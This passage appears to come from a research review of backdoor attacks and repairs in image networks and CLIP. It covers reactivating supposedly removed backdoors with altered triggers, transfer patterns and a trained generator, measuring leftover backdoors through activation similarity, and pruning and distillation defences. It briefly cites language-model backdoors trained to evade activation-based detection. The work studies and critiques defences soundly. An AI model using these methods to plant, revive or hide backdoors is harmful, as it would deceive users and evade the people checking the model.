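| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00 | 93.92 | 56.98 | 59.93 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80 | 85.15 | 43.60 | 51.04 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33 | 67.14 | 50.87 | 61.81 |
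| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76 | 71.04 | 14.02 | 40.81 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the gap between repaired and clean networks is only 8.92 points when the attack uses the weights and 2.95 when it uses queries, and the query gap disappears if the failed repairs are excluded. The query attack averaged 55.47% on the 32 networks whose backdoor had seemed to be gone. Those networks don't cover the backdoor attacks evenly (BadNets appears six times and Blended twice), but weighting each backdoor attack equally gives 56.93%, almost exactly the 56.98% for clean networks. So on this dataset, the query attack's average result is no evidence that the repaired networks still contain a backdoor.

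A low attack success rate doesn't show that a repaired network is free of a backdoor, because a repair can make a network harder to fool in general. SAU trains the network to resist small changes to its input, and query attackers averaged only 43.23% success on SAU networks, well below their rate on the clean model. Part of the backdoor could remain, hidden by this resistance. A clean network repaired with SAU would be a fairer comparison.

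The gap is much wider on Tiny ImageNet, at 31.28 points when the attacker has the weights and 26.79 when the attacker uses queries. One reason may be that Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. A single pattern has to make the target class outscore more alternatives on every picture, so the model's general fragility helps the attacker less. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, since the traffic sign dataset has 43 and its gap with the weights is only 13.81 points. Backdoors that persisted through repair may also widen the Tiny ImageNet gap, because the averages cover all attacks and repairs, including any repairs that failed.

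The limit $\varepsilon$ matters here in the same way as the number of poisoned pictures in the Retuning Attack (RA). With a very small limit, the attack fails on every network. As the limit grows, ASR approaches 100% on all the repaired networks, and presumably would on clean ones too. The published comparison uses only 0.05, which seems too large for CIFAR-10. A lower limit might separate the repaired networks from the clean ones much better.

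In slides for their 2024 conference presentation, Zhu, Liang and Wu add a different control, comparing the altered trigger with an ordinary universal adversarial attack, a single pattern that fools the network without any trigger. They report that searching from the original trigger is easier and faster, and that the altered trigger withstands random noise better. They also find that the altered trigger, unlike the ordinary pattern, acts on the network in much the same way as the original trigger.

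This is stronger evidence than the clean-model averages, because a network that is simply easy to fool should be easy to fool from either starting point. But starting from the trigger might also help the search on a clean network, since some triggers, such as Blended, already change the whole image. Running the same comparison on clean networks would settle this.

### Transfer from the attacker's own repaired models

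To find a pattern that transfers to an unseen target, Zhu, Liang and Wu minimise the sum of the losses over three of the attacker's own repaired models, so the pattern has to work on all of them. They put Neural Cleanse, NAD and I-BAU in one group and FT-SAM, SAU and FST in another, and tested each group's patterns on the other.

Patterns from the second group reached an average ASR of 85.18% on I-BAU networks. Patterns from the first group reached 80.55% on SAU networks and 70.33% on FST networks. All three figures are 15 to 37 points higher than the query attack's. But some combinations failed. The transferred pattern reached only 24.07% for Blended and 21.79% for Trojan on FST networks, and 15.56% for Input-Aware on SAU networks.

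The paper's figure for FT-SAM is unreliable. In the preprint, the FT-SAM column of the transfer table matches the I-BAU column of the table for attackers who have the model's weights to the second decimal, for all seven attacks and the average of 84.77%. The overall average of 93.92% for attackers with the weights includes the I-BAU numbers, so the mistake is probably in the transfer table. Until a corrected column appears, there is no usable evidence on how well the attack transfers to FT-SAM.

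The transfer results are also hard to compare with the others because Zhu, Liang and Wu tested them under different conditions. The transfer attacker has triggered pictures amounting to 10% of the training set instead of 2%, and the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole pattern, which may be at most 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 0.05 would give a length of 2.77. The transfer limit is therefore tighter overall, though it allows a few pixels to change a lot.

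A bigger problem is that the transfer results have no control, because the comparison with clean models covers only the weight-access and query attacks. Patterns that fool one image classifier often fool others trained on the same data. This may account for some of the transfer, but the published figures don't show how much.

### Imitating retraining in the picture

QRA tries to reproduce the effect of RA on the network's output by changing the picture instead of the weights.

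Let $W_1$ be the repaired weights and $W_R$ the weights after RA. A generator $\phi$ takes a picture and returns a pattern with values between −1 and 1, which $\varepsilon$ scales down. Min and colleagues first trained it to solve

$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\Big(f_{W_R}(x),\ f_{W_1}\big(x+\varepsilon\,\phi(x)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The training set has 500 clean pictures and 500 with the original trigger. The retuned model assigns triggered pictures to the attacker's class and clean ones to their ordinary classes, so the generator has to make the repaired model do the same.

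The generator is a plain three-layer network with about seven million weights, while the search for a universal pattern adjusts only 3,072 numbers. The generator's limit on pattern strength is also about a quarter larger, at 16 steps out of 255. It can therefore tailor a stronger pattern to each picture.

Trained this way, the generator also fooled clean models. Min and colleagues suspected that it was producing ordinary adversarial examples, so they added a penalty. They would have liked to apply it to a clean model, but an attacker may not have one, so they used a network repaired by Exact Purification (EP), with weights $W_E$:

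$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\Big(f_{W_R}(x),\ f_{W_1}\big(x+\varepsilon\,\phi(x)\big)\Big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\Big(f_{W_E}\big(x+\varepsilon\,\phi(x)\big),\,y\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $y$ is the picture's correct label. The new term is small when the EP network still classifies the altered picture correctly. Suppose two patterns fool the repaired network equally well, but the EP network gives the correct class a probability of 0.01 under the first and 0.9 under the second. With $\alpha=0.2$, the value used for most of the attacks, the penalties are 0.92 and 0.02, so training favours the second pattern.

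#### The access that QRA needs

Min and colleagues describe QRA as using "only model querying" and present it as more practical than RA because the attacker doesn't change the deployed model. That is true once the generator is ready, when the attacker runs it on a triggered picture and submits the result.

To train the generator, the attacker needs much more, starting with a copy of the repaired weights to retune, because the objective uses the retuned model's outputs. Ordinary training also requires gradients through the repaired model. Computing the penalty requires an EP model, which is made using the backdoored weights and the real trigger. An attacker who planted the backdoor might well have everything except the repaired weights.

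So QRA needs at least as much access as the version of Zhu, Liang and Wu's attack that reads the weights. The attack could still be realistic if the defender publishes the repaired model and other people deploy it unchanged. If the attacker can only query the model, they have to train the generator on a different repaired model and hope that it also works on the target.

#### What QRA achieved

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and five repairs, QRA raised the average ASR on triggered pictures by 66.13 points, from 1.92% to about 68%. RA raised it to 91.10%, so changing only the input produced about three quarters of the rise that retraining did. The QRA patterns seldom made repaired networks assign clean pictures to the attacker's class, and they had little effect on clean networks, with or without the trigger.

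Min and colleagues conclude that the pattern is "not a typical adversarial perturbation". The low ASR on clean networks partly supports this. The generator never trained against those networks, so what it learned from the EP network must have carried over to them. In this respect QRA is more selective than the universal pattern, which fools clean CIFAR-10 networks most of the time.

However, the penalty selects for patterns that fool one network but not another, and such patterns may exist for any two networks, with or without a backdoor. Training the generator against one clean network while penalising it for fooling a second clean network would test this. If the attack success rate were again high on the first and low on the second, fooling only one network would not be evidence of a leftover backdoor. Min and colleagues don't report this test.

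The low ASR on clean pictures is ambiguous too. Because the generator computes each pattern from the picture, it could learn to produce adversarial noise only when the checkerboard is present. The repaired network might then respond to the noise alone. Adding the pattern made for a triggered picture to the same picture without the trigger would show whether the trigger still contributes. A universal pattern avoids this problem, since it can't depend on the picture.

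When Min and colleagues trained the generator on one repair and tested it on others, the average ASR was 32.1%. This is far below the transfer figures for the universal pattern, but the two experiments differ too much to rank the attacks. QRA used one repaired model at a time instead of three, and its penalty removes patterns that would fool networks in general. Still, the drop from about 68% to 32.1% suggests that much of what the generator learns is specific to one repair.

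QRA also depends on RA having worked. In additional experiments with other architectures and poisoning rates, Min and colleagues left out the repaired networks on which RA had produced a low ASR, because those networks gave the generator no restored backdoor to imitate. The results therefore cover only networks already known to relearn the backdoor, and QRA can't be used to check a repair that resisted RA.

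### Altered triggers on CLIP

Zhu, Liang and Wu also tried their attack on CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with text. CLIP can classify pictures without training on the classes by choosing the class description that best fits each picture. The researchers poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 picture–caption pairs so that the trigger made CLIP choose "banana", and measured ASR on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

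They tested two repairs. One is fine-tuning on clean pairs with CLIP's usual objective, which pulls matching pictures and captions together. The other, CleanCLIP, also trains on pictures alone and on text alone, which is meant to weaken the learned link between the trigger and the caption. The attacker didn't know the final classification task and computed the pattern on picture–caption pairs.

| Attack | Fine-tuning: after repair | With weights | By transfer | CleanCLIP: after repair | With weights | By transfer |
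|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 64.60 | 82.05 | 82.73 | 17.29 | 57.76 | 47.30 |
| Blended | 49.77 | 96.57 | 98.64 | 18.57 | 89.61 | 72.65 |
| SIG | 30.91 | 92.56 | 87.99 | 21.68 | 87.04 | 82.55 |
| TrojanVQA | 82.07 | 97.14 | 97.46 | 49.82 | 87.43 | 78.25 |
| Average | 56.84 | 92.08 | 91.71 | 26.84 | 80.46 | 70.19 |

None of these is reactivation in the strict sense, because no repair brought ASR close to zero. The lowest ASR after repair was 17.29%, for CleanCLIP against BadNets. The altered trigger mostly strengthened backdoors that the repairs had weakened. A partial repair of CLIP therefore protects users less than the ASR after repair suggests.

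On the fine-tuned models, the transfer attack worked nearly as well as an attack with access to the weights. The researchers attribute this to how similar the two repairs are, so one shouldn't expect the same result for a repair that works quite differently.

The SIG results suggest that the altered trigger did more than restore the old backdoor. SIG had an ASR of 77.71% before any repair, but the altered trigger reached 92.56% after fine-tuning and 87.04% after CleanCLIP. It may activate the backdoor more strongly, or it may also fool the model as an ordinary adversarial example would. The CLIP results don't include clean-model figures, which could help distinguish these explanations. A clean CLIP model with 1,000 classes would probably be harder to push towards "banana" than a clean CIFAR-10 network would be towards one of its ten classes, but this needs measuring.

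### Adding random noise to queries

A defender who expects a query attack can add random noise to every incoming picture. The noise makes it harder to detect the small score differences that the attacker's search relies on. The table shows averages of the results that Zhu, Liang and Wu give for FST, FT-SAM, I-BAU and SAU.

| Largest noise per pixel | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.98 | 80.75 |
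| 0.02 | 88.10 | 80.52 |
| 0.03 | 83.02 | 75.66 |
| 0.04 | 76.40 | 66.37 |
| 0.05 | 68.33 | 65.44 |

The noise harms the user more than the attacker, since going from the weakest to the strongest lowers accuracy by 22.65 points but ASR by only 15.31. FT-SAM did worst, with an ASR of 74.57% and an accuracy of 70.12% at the strongest noise. For SAU, ASR rose from 71.99% to 84.11% when the noise doubled from 0.01 to 0.02, which suggests that single results here vary considerably by chance.

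Zhu, Liang and Wu list noise as a limitation of their attack and write that attacks fail at larger amplitudes, but in their own results the attack success rate never drops below 54.40% for any of the four repairs. A service could hinder this search more easily by returning only the class name, because the search needs the scores. Neither that nor a cap on queries would stop an attacker who had worked out a pattern in advance on other models.

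### A pruning method that separates the two tasks

Later repairs could in principle resist altered triggers by finding the backdoor's components more precisely. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) try to do this for the channels of an image network, the separate feature maps each layer computes. Ordinary pruning selects channels to remove to stop the backdoor. Their method also checks whether the backdoor survives in the part that pruning would remove.

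Each channel gets a mask value $a$ and a selection value $s$, both between 0 and 1. Once training has pushed $a$ close to 0 or 1, the mask keeps a fraction $a+s(1-a)$ of the channel's output, and the inverse mask keeps $(1-a)+sa$. If $s=0$, one mask keeps the channel and the other removes it. If $s=1$, both keep it, so channels used for both ordinary classification and the backdoor can stay in both versions.

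The method looks for small changes to clean pictures that fool both the full network and the version with the inverse mask. That version has lost channels needed for ordinary classification, so changes that still work on it probably rely on the backdoor. The method then adjusts the mask until the pruned network classifies the changed pictures correctly, and repeats both steps.

This method does well on the standard test. Dunnett and colleagues tested 288 combinations of attack, architecture, dataset and poisoning rate. With two clean pictures per class, the median ASR was 5.6%, compared with 51.4% for adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), but the method lost 17.3% of clean accuracy while ANP lost almost none. With 100 pictures per class, the median ASR was 4.2%, compared with 16.7% for ANP.

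Dunnett and colleagues also tested their networks against Zhu, Liang and Wu's attack and report that their method does not improve robustness to it. One possible reason is that pruning leaves the weights of the surviving channels at their backdoored values. The channels that both masks keep could then retain enough of the old response for an altered trigger to exploit.

But a repair may fail this test even if it removes the backdoor completely. If it returned a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 to exactly the state the network would have reached without poisoning, an attacker with the weights would still succeed on about 85% of pictures, the same rate as on clean networks. To get well below that figure, a repair has to make the network resistant to adversarial changes in general, which Dunnett and colleagues didn't set out to do.

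## Measuring what remains inside the network

Altered triggers can fool clean networks as well as repaired ones, so a high attack success rate (ASR) doesn't by itself show that a backdoor survived a repair. Zhu, Liang and Wu therefore also looked at activations, the numbers that neurons output when the network processes a picture. Their Backdoor Existence Coefficient (BEC) compares a repaired network's activations on triggered pictures with those of the original backdoored network. The backdoored network scores 1 and a clean network scores 0.

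### Finding the neurons that respond to the trigger

The calculation starts with trigger-activated change (TAC), the average amount by which the trigger raises a neuron's activation. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, define it for neuron $i$ in layer $l$ as

$$\text{TAC}_{l,i} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[a_{l,i}(T(x)) - a_{l,i}(x)\big],$$

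where $a_{l,i}$ is the neuron's activation and $T(x)$ is picture $x$ with the trigger. A neuron that averages 0.4 on clean pictures and 3.4 on the same pictures with the checkerboard has a TAC of 3. A neuron that goes from 5.0 to 5.1 is more active overall, but its TAC is only 0.1, so it probably contributes little to the backdoor.

Zhu, Liang and Wu use TAC to pick out the backdoor-related neurons in each layer of the backdoored network. They then record the activations of the neurons in the same positions in the repaired network and a clean one.

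### Comparing two networks' responses

Two networks can encode the same information at different scales or with their neurons in a different order, so comparing their raw activations would be misleading. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead measures whether pictures that produce similar activations in one network also do so in the other.

Let $X$ hold one network's activations, with a row for each picture and a column for each activation value, after subtracting each column's average. Let $Y$ hold the other network's. The entries of $XX^\top$ are large for pairs of pictures to which the first network responds alike. In its common linear form, CKA is

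$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert},$$

where the top line multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results, and the bottom line removes the effect of scale. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose we record the activations of one selected neuron in each network on four pictures. The first network's activations are $(2,2,0,0)$, or $(1,1,-1,-1)$ after subtracting the average. The second network's are $(0,0,6,6)$, which become $(-3,-3,3,3)$. Their CKA is 1 because both neurons separate the first two pictures from the last two. A third network with activations $(2,0,2,0)$ groups the pictures differently, and its CKA with the first is 0.

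### From similarities to a score

Even a clean network resembles the backdoored one to some extent, since both have learned to recognise the same classes. BEC therefore rescales the similarity in each layer. With $S_{D,A}$ for the CKA between the repaired and backdoored networks, $S_{C,A}$ for the CKA between the clean and backdoored networks, and $N$ for the number of layers,

$$\text{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{1-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}.$$

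If the repaired network's similarity in some layer is 0.8 and the clean network's is 0.3, the layer scores $(0.8-0.3)/(1-0.3) = 0.71$. If a second layer has similarities of 0.37 and 0.3, it scores 0.1, and the average is 0.41. Two moderate layer scores could give the same average, so the individual scores are more informative.

Zhu, Liang and Wu give the range of BEC as 0 to 1, but it can be negative. In an early layer, where most networks detect similar edges and colours, the clean network's similarity might be 0.95. A repaired network with a similarity of 0.93 would then score −0.4, although the two similarities differ by only 0.02.

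Zhu and colleagues, who proposed BI-BAU, got negative scores when they used BEC in 2026. They kept only the last ten of ResNet-18's 20 convolutional layers and passed the average through an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. On their scale, a clean network scores 0.12 and a backdoored one 0.88. Of the 49 scores they report for repaired networks, 11 are below 0.12, so those networks resemble the backdoored one less than a clean network does.

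### What Zhu, Liang and Wu found

Zhu, Liang and Wu plotted BEC against ASR for repaired networks and found that BEC often stayed high even when ASR had fallen almost to zero. They conclude that the backdoors "lie dormant" in these networks. They also plotted activations from the last four convolutional layers, with neurons sorted by TAC. The neurons that responded most strongly in the backdoored network still stood out in the repaired one.

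SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU had relatively low scores, while FST's was notably high. The researchers suggest that the first three work somewhat like adversarial training, whereas FST mainly disrupts the backdoor by resetting the last layer. This is plausible for FST because BEC covers the feature maps before the last layer. If those layers still respond to the trigger, brief retraining only has to reconnect them to the attacker's class. That would fit the results of Min and colleagues, whose FST networks readily relearned their backdoors in the Retuning Attack (RA).

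But their I-BAU networks ended with an even higher average ASR, although I-BAU had a relatively low BEC in Zhu, Liang and Wu's tests. The two groups trained their networks separately, so the comparison is only rough.

For each backdoor attack, Zhu, Liang and Wu also correlated BEC with the success rate of altered triggers when the attacker has the weights, and they found a strong correlation in most cases. But each correlation compares only six repairs, and the success rates often differ very little. For WaNet, the altered trigger reached 100% after Neural Cleanse, which had failed to remove the backdoor, and between 94.67% and 97.56% after the other five repairs. A single network that still had its whole backdoor could account for much of such a correlation.

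### What can raise the score without a backdoor

CKA subtracts each neuron's average activation, and BEC uses only triggered pictures, so the comparison excludes anything the trigger adds equally to every picture.

Suppose a neuron's activations on four triggered pictures are $(12,12,10,10)$ in the backdoored network, and the trigger contributes 10 to each. A repair removes that contribution and leaves $(2,2,0,0)$. After centring, both sets become $(1,1,-1,-1)$, so CKA is 1 even though the trigger no longer affects the neuron. In real networks the trigger's effect depends on the rest of the picture, and CKA can detect the part that varies between pictures. But a fixed patch probably has a fairly constant effect on the neurons that cover the corner where it sits. Including clean pictures in the comparison would make the score reflect this effect.

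Another problem is that the repaired network is a modified copy of the backdoored one. Neuron 17, for example, probably has a similar function in both, but neuron 17 in a separately trained clean network may do something unrelated. A repaired network could therefore score well above 0 even if no backdoor remains.

One could estimate the size of this effect by calculating BEC for a network repaired with Exact Purification (EP), which trains on the real trigger with correct labels. Neither paper that uses BEC reports this figure.

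### Low scores and fast relearning

The SAU results provide little evidence for or against the idea that a low BEC means a safer network. When the attacker had the weights, altered triggers reached an average ASR of 91.48% on SAU networks, which seems to contradict the idea. But that was only about six points higher than on clean networks, whose BEC is 0 by definition.

Retraining is a better test because clean networks resist it. Zhu and colleagues publish both BEC and ASR after RA for four repairs on CIFAR-10. These figures are averages over the seven attacks for which they report both, and BEC is the rescaled version.

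| Repair | BEC | ASR after RA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.48 | 44.12 |
| BTI-DBF | 0.14 | 71.19 |
| SAU | 0.12 | 80.35 |
| BI-BAU, untargeted | 0.11 | 9.60 |

SAU and BI-BAU networks had almost the same BEC, but SAU networks relearned most of their backdoors, while BI-BAU networks relearned very little. On WaNet, BEC was 0.1765 for SAU and 0.1764 for BI-BAU, but ASR after RA was 96.10% for SAU and 12.80% for BI-BAU. ANP networks had by far the highest average BEC but relearned less than SAU and BTI-DBF networks. The ANP network for BadNets had a BEC of 0.6174 and an ASR of only 3.60% after RA.

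BEC did better within a single repair. For BTI-DBF, attacks with higher BEC scores tended to have higher ASR after RA, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.36 for SAU and slightly negative for ANP and BI-BAU. These correlations are imprecise because each is based on only seven attacks.

Zhu and colleagues report the same BEC, 0.1639, for BTI-DBF on both BadNets and Blended, which may be a copying error. They also seem to have run some repairs more than once, so the BEC and RA results may not always come from the same network.

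Zhu and colleagues argue that BI-BAU's low BEC and resistance to RA show that it removes the backdoor from the network's deep layers. The resistance to RA is good evidence that BI-BAU removes more of the backdoor than SAU does, but BEC adds little because the two methods have similar scores. They also write that BI-BAU networks are closer to the clean model internally. BEC can't show this because its formula doesn't compare the repaired network with the clean one. A repaired network could become less like the backdoored one without becoming more like the clean one, and the negative scores suggest that some did.

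### Similarity and cause

A high BEC doesn't show that the activations it measures still affect the network's output. Suppose nine of a network's ten layers respond to the trigger exactly as they did before repair, but their response no longer affects the output of the tenth. The nine layers each score 1, so BEC is at least 0.9 unless the tenth layer's score is negative, but ASR can be zero. Whether this network is dangerous depends on how easily training can make the tenth layer respond to those activations again.

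This may be why ANP could score highly and still resist retraining on BadNets. Pruning doesn't change the remaining neurons' weights, so most of their activations may stay similar even if the pruned neurons were essential to the backdoor.

CKA can also miss part of a backdoor, because it gives most weight to the patterns that vary most between pictures. A weak remnant might hardly affect the score but still help retraining restore the backdoor faster, which could explain SAU's results.

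To find out whether certain activations matter, an experimenter has to change them and see what happens to the output, which BEC does not do. For example, the experimenter could replace the selected neurons' activations in a repaired network with those from the backdoored network, one layer at a time. If ASR jumped after a change to one layer, that would mean the later layers could still use the backdoor's signal.

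Researchers have begun to study what causes backdoor behavior in language models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* describes a method that first trains a small classifier, called a probe, to detect the backdoor from the model's activations. It then looks for the responsible attention heads, the components that move information between words. The second step is needed because a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

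An attacker could also try to defeat measures based on activations. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes language models trained so that their activations on poisoned inputs match those of clean models. To the extent that this training works, a working backdoor could get a low similarity score.

### Comparing BEC with behavioural measures

Other measures involve changing the network and observing how it behaves. They include ASR after RA, the loss on poisoned examples in the first epoch of retraining, and ASR at points along the line between the repaired and backdoored weights.

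| Measure | Needed besides the repaired network and the real trigger | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEC | Backdoored and clean networks | Which layers still respond in a similar way | Whether those responses affect the output |
| ASR after RA | Clean network as a control | Whether a little training restores the backdoor | Where the remnant is, and whether the repair made all learning faster |
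| First-epoch loss | Clean network as a control | Early relearning, before the model's answers change | Whether ASR will eventually rise |
| ASR along the weight path | Backdoored network | How soon the trigger works again on the line | Whether retraining follows that line |

ASR after RA is the most useful of these measures for judging a repair, because it directly tests whether the backdoor can return. BEC is better suited to finding where a remnant might be, once RA has shown that one probably exists. In an FST network, for instance, high scores in the convolutional layers would be a reason to repair those layers as well as the last one.

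Zhu and colleagues also ran the Query-based Reactivation Attack (QRA), which perturbs the input, on the networks they had tested with RA. On CIFAR-10, seven repairs ranked in almost the same order under both attacks, and only repairs next to each other in the ranking swapped places. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because QRA is trained to imitate the network that RA produces.

The two tests can also give opposite results for the same network. For Narcissus on Tiny ImageNet, RA raised the ASR of the BTI-DBF network to 96.80%, while QRA left it at zero. So retraining may still revive a backdoor that an altered input does not.

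The measures in the table are of little use to an ordinary defender because they all require the real trigger. BEC also requires a comparable clean network, and a defender who had one could use it instead of repairing the backdoored one. Researchers can still use these measures to compare repairs on backdoors they planted themselves.

### Estimating the trigger's effect from clean data

Iwahana and colleagues estimate TAC without the trigger. They work with the features that enter the network's last layer, since the backdoor's effects in earlier layers have to pass through these to change the answer. For each class $k$, they find the shortest shift $s$ that would move every clean picture into that class when added to its features:

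$$\min_s \tfrac12\lVert s\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot(s+z_i)\ge 0 \quad\text{for every } i \text{ and every } j\ne k.$$

Here $z_i$ stands for the features of picture $i$, and $w_k$ for the last layer's weights for class $k$.

Suppose there are only two classes, and the clean picture furthest from class $k$ scores 6 points lower for $k$ than for the other class. If moving one unit in the best direction narrows that gap by 2 points, the shortest shift that closes it is 3 units long. If one unit narrows it by 6 points, the shortest shift is 1 unit long. Iwahana and colleagues argue that backdoor training moves the boundary of the attacker's class closer to clean pictures, so they flag a class whose shift is unusually short. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the shift for the attacker's class closely matched the true TAC.

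They also argue that the shift must be small because an attacker keeps the trigger faint. This argument is less convincing, since adversarial examples show that a faint change to a picture can have a large effect inside a network. The match with the true TAC supports the method better.

Iwahana and colleagues repair the network by fine-tuning it to give the correct label even when they add the shift to a picture's features. A defender could also calculate the shift for each class in a network that someone else had repaired, and check whether any of the shifts were still unusually short.

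That check could easily miss a dormant backdoor. The shift depends only on the last layer's weights and the features of clean pictures, so it can't show whether earlier layers still respond to the trigger. FST resets the last layer, which could make every class's shift look normal while the response in the earlier layers remains.

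## Distillation and what the student inherits

Researchers use the word distillation for two different repairs, both of which train one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In neural attention distillation (NAD), the student is the backdoored network itself, so it can keep anything that training doesn't change. In ordinary knowledge distillation, the student starts from random weights and learns from the teacher's outputs, so it can pick up only what is in those outputs.

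### Matching attention maps

In NAD, the teacher is the copy fine-tuned on clean pictures, and the student learns to match its attention maps. As Li, Lyu and colleagues describe in *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), a map adds up the squared activations of all the layer's channels at each position in the picture, $A=\sum_i F_i^2$. With $A_T$ and $A_S$ for the teacher's and student's maps at layer $l$, the student minimises

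$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\beta\sum_l\left\lVert\frac{A_T^{(l)}}{\lVert A_T^{(l)}\rVert}-\frac{A_S^{(l)}}{\lVert A_S^{(l)}\rVert}\right\rVert,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\beta$ sets the weight of the matching.

A map records where a layer responds but not which channels do. Two channels with activations of 3 and 4 give the same value, 25, as two with activations of 5 and 0. A channel that is silent on clean pictures adds nothing to the map, so matching the maps does not directly change it. If Wu and Wang are right that backdoor neurons stay silent on clean pictures, NAD can affect them only indirectly, through weights they share with the rest of the network.

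NAD still did much better than fine-tuning alone in the original experiments. It reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) across six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%, while fine-tuning reduced it to 37.36%. But Li, Lyu and colleagues set $\beta$ separately for each attack, which a defender who didn't know the attack couldn't do.

The repair is also short, with about 400 updates to the backdoored weights on CIFAR-10 (2,500 pictures in batches of 64 for ten epochs). Min and colleagues' explanation for why repaired networks relearn their backdoors, that the weights are still near the old ones, could therefore apply to NAD. But they didn't test NAD, and its early updates used a high learning rate, so the weights may have moved further than expected from so few updates.

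### Altered triggers after NAD

Zhu, Liang and Wu tested networks repaired with neural attention distillation (NAD) by adding a faint, optimised pattern to the original trigger. These are the networks' attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Attack | Original trigger after NAD | Altered, with weights | Altered, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.96 | 94.78 | 49.66 |
| Input-Aware | 0.92 | 93.80 | 70.44 |
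| Trojan | 5.77 | 96.38 | 60.87 |
| WaNet | 0.73 | 96.21 | 77.65 |
| Blended | 47.64 | 99.82 | 14.14 |
| SSBA | 70.77 | 99.72 | 88.53 |
| LF | 75.47 | 99.41 | 17.01 |
| Average | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 |

The rise from 29.04% to 97.16% overstates how much came back, because NAD had never removed Blended, SSBA or LF. For the other four attacks, ASR averaged 2.35% after the repair and 95.29% once an attacker with access to the weights had altered the trigger, which meets the usual definition of reactivation.

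The search's success is weaker evidence that the old backdoor survived, because the same search reached 85.00% on clean networks, only about ten points lower. When attackers could only query the network, success averaged about 65% across the four backdoors, compared with 56.98% on clean networks. Patterns computed on networks repaired by FT-SAM, SAU and FST had the highest average, 99.51% on NAD networks over the seven attacks, but that experiment did not include clean networks for comparison.

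### The teacher's learning rate and the attacker's training

Even before any reactivation test, NAD's ability to achieve a low ASR depends heavily on the teacher. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, counted a backdoor as removed if its ASR fell to 5% or less. They planted BadNets in 14 separately trained CIFAR-10 networks. At first NAD removed it from none of them, because they had fine-tuned the teacher at a learning rate too low to remove its own backdoor. With a rebuilt teacher, NAD succeeded on 13 of the 14. Average ASR was 2.2%, but the remaining network had an ASR of 13.8%.

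In their results for fine-tuning alone, success depended sharply on the learning rate. At 0.05, fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all 14 networks. At 0.02 it succeeded on one, and at 0.01 on none, leaving an average ASR of 85.6%. A defender without the trigger couldn't measure ASR, and so couldn't use it to tell a teacher fine-tuned at 0.01 from a good one.

The attacker's training settings also matter. BackdoorBench is a widely used toolkit for comparing attacks and repairs. With its settings, NAD left an average ASR of 1.4% on the toolkit's own BadNets networks and 48% on Xu, Xu and Zhu's. The toolkit trains networks for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, while Xu, Xu and Zhu trained theirs for 40 epochs at 0.1. NAD worked when they copied the toolkit's full recipe, but it failed on all three networks they tried when they copied only the learning rate, so the learning rate alone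 doesn't explain the difference.

Another comparison varied only whether the learning rate fell during the attacker's training. Fine-tuning, NAD and a pruning method removed BadNets in all 33 cases when the rate fell, but in only 15 of 33 when it stayed constant. On four other attacks, including Blended and LF, the three repairs succeeded in 1 of 69 cases. This agrees with Zhu, Liang and Wu's finding that NAD left Blended and LF largely in place.

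Xu, Xu and Zhu found that, because of a mistake in their own code, the defender's clean pictures were the same ones the attacker had relabelled, with their correct labels restored. When they drew the two sets independently, the number of successful repairs in their main comparison fell from 47 to 37 out of 48. So a repair may look better than it is if the clean pictures overlap with the poisoned ones.

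*TARE* is mainly about how much accuracy networks lose when they are repaired. To measure this, Xu, Xu and Zhu trained a twin of each backdoored network without the poison and repaired it the same way. On their own networks, NAD lowered the twin's accuracy by 1.64 points and the backdoored network's by 1.49. Such twins would also be the right control for a reactivation test, but they used them only to study accuracy.

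### Learning from outputs alone

An ordinary student never receives the teacher's weights, and if its architecture is different, no straight line in weight space connects the two. The proximity explanation therefore doesn't apply to it directly. Anything the student inherits has to come through the teacher's outputs on the pictures used for distillation.

The teacher's outputs contain more information than a label. Suppose the teacher gives three classes scores of 8, 4 and 0. The usual conversion to probabilities gives about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003. Distillation often first divides the scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher assigns higher probabilities.

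If the distillation pictures contain no trigger, however, the teacher never produces the backdoor response for the student to copy. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for four common attacks on ImageNet. BadNets had an ASR of 99.11% in a ResNet-50 teacher and 0.11% in its ResNet-18 student. With 1,000 classes, 0.11% is about the rate expected if the trigger had no effect.

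### A trigger that clean pictures already contain

Lee and colleagues then designed a backdoor that does show up in the teacher's outputs on clean pictures. Their method, Discover-and-Relabel (DAR), looks for a pattern that many ordinary pictures already share. One version uses a four-by-four-pixel patch in the bottom right corner, and the other uses the picture's low-frequency content, meaning its broad variations in brightness and colour.

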